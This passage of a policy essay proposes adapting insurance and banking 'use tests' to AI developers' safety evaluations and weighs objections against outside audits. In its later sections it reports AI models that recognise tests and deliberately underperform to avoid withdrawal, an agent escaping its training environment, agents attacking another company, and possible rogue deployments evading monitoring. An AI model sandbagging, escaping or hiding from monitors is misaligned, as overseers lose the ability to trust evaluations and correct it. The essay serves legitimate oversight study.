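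According to the blog post's reply, bank examiners failed to notice how heavily banks such as First Republic relied on short-term borrowing to fund long-term loans. This warning also applies to a use test, because access to a firm's real figures helps only if the supervisor understands them. A use test concerns the measurements a firm makes for itself, whereas in a stress test the supervisor chooses a hypothetical crisis and checks whether the bank would survive it. Conti-Brown and Vanatta, in *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, describe supervision as a way for government and banks to manage financial risk jointly. A use test fits that description closely because the supervisor works through the firm's own tools.

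The proposal closest in substance to a use test comes from Homewood and colleagues. They propose that an independent reviewer check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, which they distinguish from checking whether the framework is adequate. If a framework makes safeguards depend on evaluation results, the reviewer has to check whether the developer actually based its safeguards on those results. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an Emirati technology company, had committed to commissioning such reviews.

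However, the paper concentrates on voluntary reviews, and the developer writes the framework that the reviewer applies. If the framework mentions only a weak evaluation, the developer could comply fully while its managers relied on a stronger one. Under a use test, the reviewer would also look for any other evaluation the managers used to make their decision.

None of these writers appears to propose a use test by name. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Frimpong on Supervising Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a recent study of AI oversight by Victor Frimpong covers five supervisory regimes, but supervision of insurers' and banks' risk models is not one of them. The adaptation below is therefore new, and it starts from the insurance rule.

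### Translating the rule for AI developers

The rule could apply to companies that develop the most capable AI models, which Wills suggests identifying by computing power or other technical measures. It could begin with the dangers that safety frameworks already focus on, such as chemical and biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Solvency II's partial internal models are a precedent for starting with a limited scope.

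Within those areas, the rule should cover every evaluation that the developer files and every evaluation whose results reach the people making a covered decision. If it covered only filed evaluations, a developer could hide its best test from the regulator by not filing it. Other work, such as engineers' quick checks and exploratory research, could be exempt, but the developer should have to disclose any result, however informal, that indicates more danger than the filed figure for the same risk. Without that requirement, staff could label an alarming experiment as research and tell managers about it by word of mouth.

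CEIOPS rejected a compulsory list of uses because insurers' businesses differ so much. AI developers differ less in the decisions that create danger. They all train models, use them internally, release them in some form and protect them from theft. A short compulsory list of decisions is therefore easier to defend for AI than for insurance, as long as the developer still chooses the tests.

| Decision | What the evaluation should help to settle | A record that would show use |
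|---|---|---|
| Further training | Whether to continue, pause or do more safety work first | Results from a saved version of the AI model, dated before the decision to continue |
| Internal deployment | Which staff and AI agents may use the AI model, and with what permissions | Access settings before and after the result |
| Release | Whether to release it, to whom and with which functions | The approval memo, with the result and the threshold |
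| Safeguards | How strict filters, monitoring and checks on users should be | A log of settings that engineers changed because of the result |
| Security | How strongly to protect the AI model against theft | Controls and spending that rise with measured capability |

A decision rests on an evaluation if the people responsible had the result beforehand and would have decided differently if the result had been different enough. The second condition is hard to prove afterwards, but a developer can make it easier by writing down in advance which results would change its plans. For example, it might commit to letting only 40 named employees use an AI model if the model completes more than half of a set of hacking tasks.

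Internal deployment should be listed separately because a company can begin it quietly. *Certified Safe* identifies unsanctioned internal use as a way for developers to evade an approval scheme. The scheme it describes begins before training, when the developer must estimate how the AI model's capabilities will progress. A use test could also require this estimate, because comparing it with later results would show whether the developer understood what it was building.

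The insurance rule on frequency is easy to apply to AI developers. A developer that tests each saved version of an AI model for its own purposes could not send the regulator just one figure a year. An insurer's board is also responsible for its model. Under the same rule, an AI developer's directors would be responsible for the evaluation system and could not leave it entirely to the safety team.

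An insurer must submit documentary evidence that its model meets the standards, and an AI developer should likewise bear the burden of proof. Homewood and colleagues sort the possible evidence into four kinds. Structural evidence includes organisation charts and published policies, and procedural evidence includes internal reports. Operational evidence, such as staff interviews, concerns what people do in practice, and technical evidence comes from monitoring systems and code. For a use test, operational and technical evidence should usually count most. A log can show that an engineer cut an AI agent's permissions two days after a worrying result, whereas an organisation chart can show only that a safety panel exists.

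Interviews are particularly useful because, according to the same paper, employees may tell a reviewer about problems they have not raised with senior managers. But they may also censor themselves. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators working inside a company could observe how staff make, escalate and document decisions, which would reduce reliance on what employees choose to say.

A rule modelled on another part of Solvency II would help a regulator judge the evaluations themselves. At least once a year, an insurer must review the causes of profits and losses in each major business unit and show how the risk categories in its model explain them. A developer could review its incidents in the same way. After a serious misuse, a failed safeguard or an unexpected action by an internal AI agent, it would show whether any evaluation had measured the relevant ability and what the developer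 had expected based on the result.

Supervisors may also require an insurer to run its model on a benchmark portfolio to check the model's calibration. The AI counterpart could be an older AI model whose abilities many testers have measured. If others can get it to complete 60 per cent of a set of tasks and the developer's method gets only 30 per cent, the developer's elicitation is too weak, and the developer's scores for new AI models are probably too low as well.

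Some differences between internal and filed figures would be legitimate. A developer may run a quick test every few days and a three-week test before release. It may set itself a stricter threshold than the regulator does, or have officials come to its premises to see the details of dangerous tasks instead of sending them out. It may also assume different attackers for different decisions, because a thief with a copy of an AI model can do things that a paying customer cannot. In each case, the developer should be able to trace both figures to the same records and explain how much each assumption contributes to the difference. It should not be allowed to file a result from an older version, or from a test with fewer attempts, just because the score is lower.

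Managers could still overrule a result if they recorded their reasons before acting. It would be useful to add Britain's requirement of timely action, because a developer whose managers found a reason to set aside every high score would then have trouble passing the use test.

The hardest part of the use test to apply to AI is the consequence of failing it. An insurer that fails can fall back on the standard formula, but AI regulation has no equivalent. Regulators could instead presume danger, requiring a developer without approval for its own evaluations to treat each new AI model as if it had crossed the threshold and apply the corresponding safeguards. Approval would then be valuable to a developer, just as a lower capital requirement is valuable to an insurer. Homewood and colleagues offer a milder possibility. Even in their most comprehensive version of a compliance review, the company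 would delay certain actions only until it complied in key areas.

### A worked case: 20 per cent or 55 per cent

A hypothetical developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards and tighter security once an AI model can complete 50 of 100 hacking tasks. Its regulatory team gives the model plain prompts and one attempt at each task, and the model completes 20. Its security team trains a copy of the model further on similar problems and gives it software tools and several attempts at each task. This copy completes 55. Both teams record their results accurately.

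Without a use test, the regulator receives a filing that contains no false statement but reports the score of 20 per cent, which puts the AI model 30 points below the threshold. Management, meanwhile, restricts internal access to the model because of the score of 55 per cent.

Under a use test, the security team's run is a covered evaluation because managers relied on it when they restricted access. The developer has to file it and explain the 35-point gap. To explain the gap, the developer repeats the tasks, adding one kind of help at a time. Extra attempts raise the score from 20 to 28 per cent, tools raise it to 40, and further training raises it to 55.

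The developer can now match the figures to its decisions. Its customers will use the AI model on the company's servers, with tools and as many attempts as they are willing to pay for, but they won't be able to train it. The relevant figure for release is therefore 40 per cent. An employee with direct access or a thief who copied the AI model could train it, so the relevant figure for internal access and security is 55 per cent. The developer must tighten both immediately, although it may be able to release the AI model with its existing safeguards. If it later lets customers train their own versions, the 55 per cent figure will apply to them as well. The original 20 per cent figure does not apply to any of these decisions.

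Chance variation in the scores makes these decisions less certain. If the tasks are independent, a 95 per cent confidence interval around the score of 55 runs from about 45 to 65, so a manager who disliked the result could argue that the true rate was below the threshold. The interval around 40 runs from about 30 to 50, which leaves almost no margin for the release. The developer should decide before testing how to handle this uncertainty, perhaps by acting whenever the upper end of the interval reaches the threshold. It could also run more tasks, since 400 would narrow the interval around 40 to about 35 to 45.

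The regulator discovers the gap in this case only because the security team ran the stronger test. If everyone had used only plain prompts, the managers and the regulator would both have relied on the 20 per cent figure, and the developer could have passed the use test with a badly misleading result. Checking the method on an older, well-measured AI model would give the regulator some chance of noticing, because the weak method would probably give that model a suspiciously low score too.

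## The case that compulsory use would be hollow or harmful

### Staged use

A developer could keep every record a use test calls for and still make its decisions on other grounds. Suppose its executives settle a release date over a weekend, relying on a private test and news of a competitor's launch. On Tuesday a committee receives the filed evaluation, discusses it for twenty minutes and approves the release. The minutes accurately show that the committee considered the result before the formal decision. An inspector who reads them can't tell that the discussion had no chance of changing the decision.

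Bank supervisors also have no mechanical way to tell real use from staged use. The Basel Committee acknowledged that they would often need considerable judgement. Its second consultative paper on Basel II described internal use in detailed, prescriptive language, which the final text replaced with principles. A firm can stage compliance under either approach, by working through a detailed list item by item or by arguing about what a principle means.

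The volume of paperwork would make staging easier. A developer that tests a saved version of its AI model every three days, and documents five decisions each time, produces about 600 records a year. Most of the sign-offs would become routine. Juneja and Sane describe the same problem in banks, where they argue that an employee who approves a thousand of an AI system's recommendations a day is not overseeing the system at all.

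Paperwork could also make the evaluations worse. Juneja and Sane expect that banks facing demands for more documentation will choose AI models that are easy to document over those that suit them best, or put off using AI. Developers might likewise choose evaluations that are easy to document. Three weeks of probing by biologists is usually more informative than a fixed set of biology questions, but it produces notes, abandoned attempts and disagreements about what they mean, rather than a dated score that is easy to file.

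The best answer is for supervisors to rely less on documents. Juneja and Sane want examiners to ask to see how the system behaves in practice, including the limits the bank set and the occasions when staff overrode the system, instead of asking for the validation report. An AI supervisor could similarly compare a developer's results with its access settings, safeguards and release dates. Minutes are easy to stage, but a developer that restricts access to its AI model every time a score rises has still restricted access, even if it did so only to impress the inspector. Britain's insurance rules already move in this direction by requiring timely action.

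A developer's behaviour can still be ambiguous, because its private test and the filed evaluation will often agree. If both indicate danger and the developer tightens security, a supervisor can't tell which result the developer acted on. The supervisor can tell only when the two disagree, and a developer with three or four major releases a year won't produce many such cases. Decisions about staff permissions and monitoring are far more frequent, so a supervisor would probably learn more from those than from the releases.

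### Prudent figures and best estimates

Regulators and managers often need different numbers. Suppose a bank makes many loans of £10,000 each, and 2 per cent of the borrowers default each year. The bank loses 30 per cent of a defaulted loan in normal times and 50 per cent in a recession, so its expected annual loss per loan is £60 if it assumes normal losses and £100 if it assumes recession losses. Capital has to last through bad years, so £100 is the better basis for a capital requirement. But a bank that built £100 into the price of every loan would lose customers to a rival that built in £60.

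Safety evaluations often deliberately measure the worst case, because testers want to know what a capable attacker could achieve. Suppose experts who spend a week attacking an AI model's filters get a harmful answer in 60 of every 1,000 attempts, while ordinary customers who try to misuse the model succeed in two of every 1,000. The experts' figure is right for deciding whether the filters would stop a well-organised terrorist group. But a product team that wants to know whether the filters turn away too many biology students needs data on ordinary use. If the team had to rely on the experts' figure, it might block many legitimate questions for little benefit.

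Compulsory use could also make the safety test less cautious. Managers who have to run a product on a pessimistic figure will press the testers to soften it, with good reason, because the figure overstates the danger from ordinary customers. A best estimate is usually most useful for the firm's own decisions, but a regulator worried about a catastrophe wants a safety margin added to it.

The banking rules contain a good solution to this. Banks often have to adjust their estimates before entering them in the capital formula, for example by raising a very low estimate to a regulatory minimum. According to the Basel Committee's newsletter, the use test generally applies to the estimates before these adjustments. The bank and its supervisor therefore rely on the same measurement, and the rules then add a margin of caution that everyone can see.

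An AI developer could keep one log of every test attempt, recording the tools, the safeguards and the tester's skill. The product team and the regulator could each draw the figure they needed from it. The regulator could apply a fixed margin, for example by treating any score within ten points of a threshold as having crossed it. If the regulator set the margin before the tests began, managers would have less reason to argue about how cautious the testers should be.

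Some tests don't fit this arrangement. Training a copy of an AI model to be as dangerous as possible reveals little about how ordinary customers will use the model, so the developer needs a separate test for that and has to explain why the figures differ. The Basel Committee treats a difference without a convincing explanation as a reason to doubt management's commitment to the estimates. But a large AI developer can usually produce an explanation, and each one the regulator accepts gives the developer more room to keep a second set of figures.

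### Harm to outsiders

An insurer that charges too little for a risk eventually loses its own money, but much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on outsiders and so would not count in the formula b/(u·c). Suppose a careless evaluation leaves a one-in-200 chance of an attack that does £20 billion of damage, which makes the expected damage £100 million. If courts, customers and investors make the developer bear a tenth of that, its own expected loss is £10 million. If a month's delay for better testing would cost it £30 million, the developer is better off releasing the model immediately, even though the delay would be well worth its cost to society.

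Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, describe a financial system full of well-resourced, profit-maximising participants who care little about social consequences and look for ways around controls. They expect the most common malicious use of AI in finance to come from employees who stay within the law but harm society, and sometimes their own employer. An AI company manager whose bonus depends on a launch date has a similar conflict of interest, because an accident two years later would hurt the company, but the manager may have left by then.

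Losses from security failures probably do the most to make up the difference, because the developer is often the first victim. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable AI models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped its closed training environment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes the company as saying the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Developers should therefore feel fairly strong pressure to build good tests of whether a model can break out, but much less for tests of whether it could help someone plan a biological attack, since they might never learn that their model had played a part.

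A developer's reputation suffers only if somebody traces the harm to that developer. If several companies' AI models could have given an attacker the same help, the public may blame the whole industry. Liability is limited because a company can't pay out more than its assets and insurance cover. A disaster ten times larger than one that just bankrupts the company costs its shareholders no more. Competition further weakens the incentive to be careful. OpenAI argues for shared rules so that cautious developers don't fall behind, which implies that a developer's own interests won't reliably make it cautious.

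Experience is also slow to correct mistakes about rare dangers. Danielsson and Uthemann cite a database of financial crises in which a typical developed country has a systemic crisis one year in 43. AI developers often replace their models within months. A mistaken evaluation of a rare danger will usually go out of use before any event contradicts it.

A developer would have to hand over worse results whatever its own interests, but if it doesn't care about the people at risk, it may never run the test that would reveal the danger. For dangers that fall mainly on outsiders, a regulator would therefore have to require a minimum amount of testing rather than rely on pressure for quality to produce it.

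### Tests that staff stop running

A duty to disclose alarming results even from informal experiments could discourage staff from experimenting. An engineer who spends an afternoon checking whether an AI model can do something worrying may end up delaying a launch. The engineer's manager might therefore ask for a lawyer's approval first, or suggest that the engineer work on something else. The company would then know less about its own AI model, even though nobody had hidden anything.

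The rule would also make the teams that experiment most look the most dangerous. Suppose each quick experiment has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. A team that runs 20 independent experiments a month then has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, against about 10 per cent for a team that runs two. If every alarm brings restrictions, the first team will soon run fewer experiments.

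Regulators could reduce this effect by separating the duty to record a result from the result's consequences. Staff would log an alarming finding at once, and the developer would not widen access to the AI model until someone had repeated the experiment. Only a confirmed result would trigger a limit. If the repeat is independent of the original, the chance of a false alarm in both falls to 0.25 per cent per experiment, and the busy team's monthly risk drops from 64 per cent to about 5 per cent. A supervisor could also track how many exploratory tests a developer runs and ask about any sudden fall.

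Presuming a model dangerous without an approved evaluation would also help, because a developer would gain nothing by not looking for dangers. But a regulator can presume only dangers that somebody has already named. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, predicts further transformative capabilities as AI models improve. In a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki admits to not knowing what these will be and adds that "we may not be testing for them today". Developers are most likely to find such capabilities by exploring freely. A badly designed duty to report could discourage that exploration, and the damage could be greatest for these unknown capabilities, because regulators have the least to offer as a substitute.

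### A measure that triggers limits

Pachocki's post also began an argument about what happens when regulators or companies attach limits to a measure that developers use in their own research. The measure was perplexity, which shows how well an AI model predicts text it has not seen before. If the model gives a probability of one in four to each piece of text that actually comes next, its perplexity is 4, and a lower figure is better. Researchers often work with its logarithm, known as pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a very large body of text. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when authorities rely on it for control. Danielsson and Uthemann apply this observation, known as Goodhart's law, to financial regulation.

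Pachocki proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they had reached a specified milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea at the end of the month. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to a developer that didn't.

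Developers already rely on perplexity, which is one of the main qualities a use test checks for. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool that can, for example, forecast how strong an AI model will be after pretraining. But he thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

One objection is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which an AI model learns from rewards to do things such as solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on loss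 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's own chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart.

Developers could also game a required evaluation. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan argued that a developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse without making the AI model any weaker, at almost no cost. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. An AI model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to text that does occur. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones would be harder to catch, and a developer may have honest reasons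 for changing its training data or objective.

Even without gaming, the figures are hard to compare between companies. AI models process text in pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two AI models each give the next word a probability of one in 16. If one treats the word as a single token, its perplexity is 16. If the other splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one in four, its perplexity is only 4, although it predicted the word no better. A single limit for all companies would need a shared unit, such as the loss per character.

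Kaplan's remaining concern was that limiting pretraining would push developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

A use test would help with gaming more than with this shift of effort. If a developer distorted its reported loss, its researchers could no longer use that figure to forecast the strength of the next AI model. They would probably keep an undistorted version for themselves, which the developer would then have to file. But if the researchers understood the distortion well enough to correct for it in their heads, there would be no undistorted figure to file. When a developer moves its effort into reinforcement learning, the loss it files may be accurate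 and its researchers may depend on it every day, but the AI model has become more dangerous in a way that loss doesn't measure.

The obvious remedy is to cover more measures. Kaplan suggested also tracking an AI model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how far it speeds up AI research. A use test suits this, because once managers judge AI models by their reinforcement learning results, the developer has to file those results too. But any measure that triggers a burdensome limit gives the developer a reason to game it, so the regulator would still need people able to inspect the tests. Larsen and colleagues accept that perplexity can be gamed and still favour a limit on it, provided a reasonable third party acts as judge. They expect people to notice the worst gaming and improve the standard over time.

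### Tests that AI models recognise

Even an evaluation that everyone relies on in good faith can be wrong. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, its newer models can often detect when they are being tested.

Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's awareness of being tested affects its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. A 2026 overview, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, describes a more worrying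 case from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. In its evaluation of Meta's Muse Spark, the model identified scenarios as tests and deliberately underperformed so that Meta would not withdraw it.

Suppose an AI model misbehaves in 1 per cent of all audit transcripts, but never in the 43 per cent where awareness of the test shapes its choices. Its rate of misbehaviour in the other 57 per cent is then about 1.75 per cent. The rate in ordinary use could be much higher if the model most easily recognises the tests that would otherwise be most likely to provoke misbehaviour. The managers and the regulator would both see the 1 per cent figure, and the developer would pass the use test.

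Quality pressure may offer some protection, because a developer that depends on its AI models has a reason to watch them outside formal tests. AIAIAI.FYI reports that OpenAI also monitors its AI models during training and internal use. Where managers base decisions on that monitoring, a use test would let the regulator compare the monitoring records with the results of formal tests. This comparison has limits, because an AI model may also notice the monitoring, and the rare opportunity for serious harm that a test tries to imitate may never arise in ordinary use. In the passage Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects AI models to become even more aware of tests as pretraining improves, and the main current methods of auditing their behaviour to become less reliable.

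## The case for relying on outside testing instead

If a firm's managers and its regulator can both rely on the same wrong result, the regulator has a reason to stop relying on the firm's measurements. It could instead prescribe the calculation or bring in independent testers. Bank regulators took a large step towards prescribing the calculation in 2017, although their rules had included a use test since 2004.

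### Why regulators restricted firms' own models

A bank's capital ratio is its capital divided by its risk-weighted assets, in which each loan or investment counts according to its risk. A £100 million loan with a risk weight of 50 per cent counts as £50 million. A bank that sets the weights with its own risk model can improve its ratio by lowering them, without raising capital or selling loans. According to the Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2017), many people who relied on these ratios lost faith in them at the height of the global financial crisis.

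The Basel Committee published its response on 7 December 2017. Its summary of the reforms, *Finalising Basel III* (2017), gives several reasons for restricting banks' internal models. Studies had found that risk-weighted assets varied more between banks than differences in actual risk could explain. Banks also had an incentive to produce low risk weights. And some assets, such as loans to borrowers who rarely default, are impossible to model reliably.

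A use test does little to reduce differences between banks. Suppose two banks lend to the same company, and one bank's model assigns the loan a risk weight of 40 per cent while the other's assigns it 80 per cent. Both banks may genuinely use these figures to price loans and set limits, so both would pass. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that the Committee's American members shared the aim of making risk-weighted assets easier to compare.

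The reforms went furthest on operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. Some banks had lost more than the capital they held against this risk, and losses such as fines for misconduct are hard to predict with a model. The Committee therefore stopped banks from using internal models for operational risk and replaced four permitted approaches with one formula, so banks no longer decide how their own losses count. The formula multiplies a component that grows with a bank's income by another that depends on its losses over the previous ten years.

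The Committee was more selective about credit risk. Banks can no longer model shareholdings. For loans to other financial institutions and to companies in groups with annual revenues above €500 million, they may still estimate the probability of default but not the size of the loss. For loans to households and smaller companies, they may still estimate both, with minimum values for some of the inputs.

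The Committee also set a floor on the combined result, so that risk-weighted assets calculated with a bank's own models may not fall below 72.5 per cent of the figure from the standardised approaches. A bank that calculates €60 billion with its own models and €100 billion with the standardised approaches has to use €72.5 billion. At a minimum capital ratio of 8 per cent, that raises its capital requirement from €4.8 billion to €5.8 billion. The Committee planned to start the floor at 50 per cent in January 2022 and reach 72.5 per cent in January 2027, but later delayed the timetable by a year. Banks must also disclose the standardised figure (Basel Committee, 2017), so outsiders can see how much each bank gains from using its own models.

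Switzerland's capital regime for insurers, the Swiss Solvency Test, became binding in 2011, and many insurers met it with internal models. The supervisor, FINMA, then had to examine many complicated models whose results it could not easily compare. Under a FINMA circular in force since January 2017, an insurer normally uses a standard model and may use its own only if the standard one does not capture its risks adequately. An insurer in the European Union has to show that its model is good, but it does not first have to show that it needs one, as a Swiss insurer does. An AI regulator could similarly ask a developer to explain why the regulator's tests don't suit its AI model before accepting other tests.

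Neither retreat was complete. The Basel reforms let banks keep their own estimates where losses are common enough to check them, as with household loans, and restricted those estimates where losses are rare. Mass-casualty attacks carried out with the help of an AI model are extremely rare, so the Basel Committee's reasoning counts against relying on a developer's own figures for the worst dangers. But a regulator has no more data on rare events than the firm does, so a calculation it prescribes can still be badly wrong, even though it removes the firm's discretion and makes results comparable.

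### Four levels of assurance

AI has no prescribed calculation yet, so the practical alternative to a developer's own figures is an independent examination. How much examiners can establish depends on their access to the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of the most advanced developers. At the lower levels, auditors mostly take the company's word and can draw conclusions about only one system. They take less on trust as the level rises.

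| Level | Length and access | What auditors could find | What they could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; remote access to several versions of one AI model, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
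| 2. Moderate | At least several months; partial access to the systems' inner workings, decision records and staff in several departments | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; failure to follow policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas outside the sample; hidden systems; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years; full access to all AI models, and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
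| 4. Very high | Continuous; several independent teams, short-notice inspections and checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues give sample conclusions that show how the levels differ. A first-level auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. That result depends on what the auditor could test in three weeks as well as on the system itself. A second-level auditor might report that it reproduced the company's own capability evaluations and confirmed that the company followed its procedure for approving a particular release. At the third level, the auditor could confirm from records of computing power that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size. At the fourth,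 the auditor could confirm compliance with limits on dangerous training even if the company was trying to cheat, which is the standard of proof that arms control treaties need.

A regulator would learn almost nothing about compliance-only evaluations from a first-level audit, because the auditor cannot see whether practice matches the documents. Second-level auditors should be the first to find a second set of evaluations. They rerun a sample of the developer's tests, read its release checklists and records of decisions, and ask staff in different departments how they actually make those decisions. They still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, so a developer that kept its better results out of the sampled records could avoid detection. Third-level auditors would review major decisions as the company made them and could read internal messages about safety, which would make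 it much harder for the company to keep two sets of figures.

Brundage and colleagues recommended the first level as a minimum for advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered the first level achievable immediately and expected the second to be achievable by the middle of 2026. They thought the third might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth late that year, given large investments. A regulator that wants to replace the developer's figures with outside ones can therefore get limited assurance now, but the levels that would let it ignore the developer's account are still in development.

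Auditors' independence matters at every level. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to proposals, including a bill before the US House of Representatives, under which licensed private organisations would audit the largest developers. The developers would typically choose and pay their auditors, who would then have a financial reason not to be too strict. The objection also applies to existing law, since Illinois already requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the developer to pay the auditor at the third level, but not at the first two.

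### Assessors inside the company

Most outside testers have worked remotely, sending requests to an AI model and studying its replies. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get access similar to an employee's, usually in the developer's offices. They can use the developer's internal systems, question its staff and read its documents. Charnock and colleagues described the first two of these in September 2026.

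In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor the AI agents working inside the company. The employee found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about, and the company fixed one within 24 hours. METR said that another would have been "highly non-obvious" to someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is good evidence for working on site. But the exercise did not examine what happened after the monitoring raised an alarm, such as whether the right people reviewed it in time. It was also a single engagement, with a follow-up only tentatively planned and no published procedure for cases where Anthropic declined to act.

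METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the other engagement, which took place after OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling untrustworthy AI, spent six days at OpenAI instead of the two originally planned, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

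The extra visits gave the investigators much more evidence. They started with about 285 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied another 1,196, some of which overlapped with the first set. A fixed two-day visit would have given them a much narrower view of the incident, and they say they substantially revised their report after each return visit.

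Even then, their access was limited. They could not question the main AI model involved, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident, or retrieve data directly from OpenAI's infrastructure. They estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of the relevant activity. The three of them had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes that the team was sometimes slow to notice. The agreement also did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the full extent of the damage or OpenAI's plans for fixing the problem. Those omissions matter for a use test, which is mainly about what a company does with what it learns.

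OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the engagement. METR stated that, apart from redactions noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no fee, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's AI models, worth roughly $400,000. But its investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They admitted that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction choices, though they stand by their conclusions. Investigators with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

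The companies have since promised evaluators more access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting evaluators permanently, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk assessment teams. OpenAI's Sam Altman then committed to employee-like access, and the heads of xAI and Microsoft expressed general support. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They want evaluators to control the text of the reports and developers to redact only sensitive information, not findings they merely find embarrassing.

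Some other industries already have inspectors on site continuously. American regulators keep examiners at banks with more than $500 billion in assets and at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant. Inspectors who stay a long time may grow too close to the people they inspect, so senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. Unlike these inspectors, who work for the state, evaluators have so far been admitted by AI developers under voluntary agreements, and a developer that expected bad findings could decline.

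### A common measure across companies

METR has also shown that outsiders can assess several developers together. Its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covers the most capable AI models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in February and March, including unreleased ones. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the work. METR ran six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, such as trying to hack METR's own infrastructure. It combined the results with private information from the companies about incidents, monitoring and how they used AI agents. The three weeks at Anthropic were part of this project.

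METR's report is about rogue deployments, its term for groups of AI agents that keep running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

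METR's assessment of four companies comes closer than anything else in AI to what the Basel Committee wanted from its standardised figures, because one assessor applied one approach to all of them. METR also assessed the companies over a period rather than waiting for a release, so it could cover AI models already in use inside them. The companies let METR publish without their approval, although Charnock and colleagues note that the published version leaves out some supporting context without marking every omission.

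Outside reviewers can also start from the developer's own assessment, which takes fewer resources than running new tests. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk that one of its AI models, Claude Opus 4.6, would commit sabotage, and gave its opinion on whether the evidence was adequate. Reviewers can find gaps in the developer's argument this way, but they still depend on the evidence the developer chose to assemble, a weakness that new testing is supposed to remove.

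### Whether outside testing can replace a use test

Outside testing answers several objections to a use test. An independent tester doesn't profit from an early release. It can set the same tasks for every company and keep them secret, so that developers can't train their AI models to pass them. It can also test for dangers that mainly affect people outside the company, such as help with biological weapons, which a developer has too little reason of its own to measure well.

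However, an outside test shows what an AI model can do, but not what the developer relies on, which is the subject of a use test. In the earlier example, a developer's regulatory team filed a score of 20 per cent on a set of hacking tasks while its security team obtained 55. Suppose an outside tester, who can use tools but cannot train the AI model further, gets a score of 40. The regulator now knows that 20 is too low, but not that the developer has a score of 55 or that management restricted internal access because of it. Since the threshold in that example was 50, the regulator would reach the wrong conclusion about the security the AI model needs.

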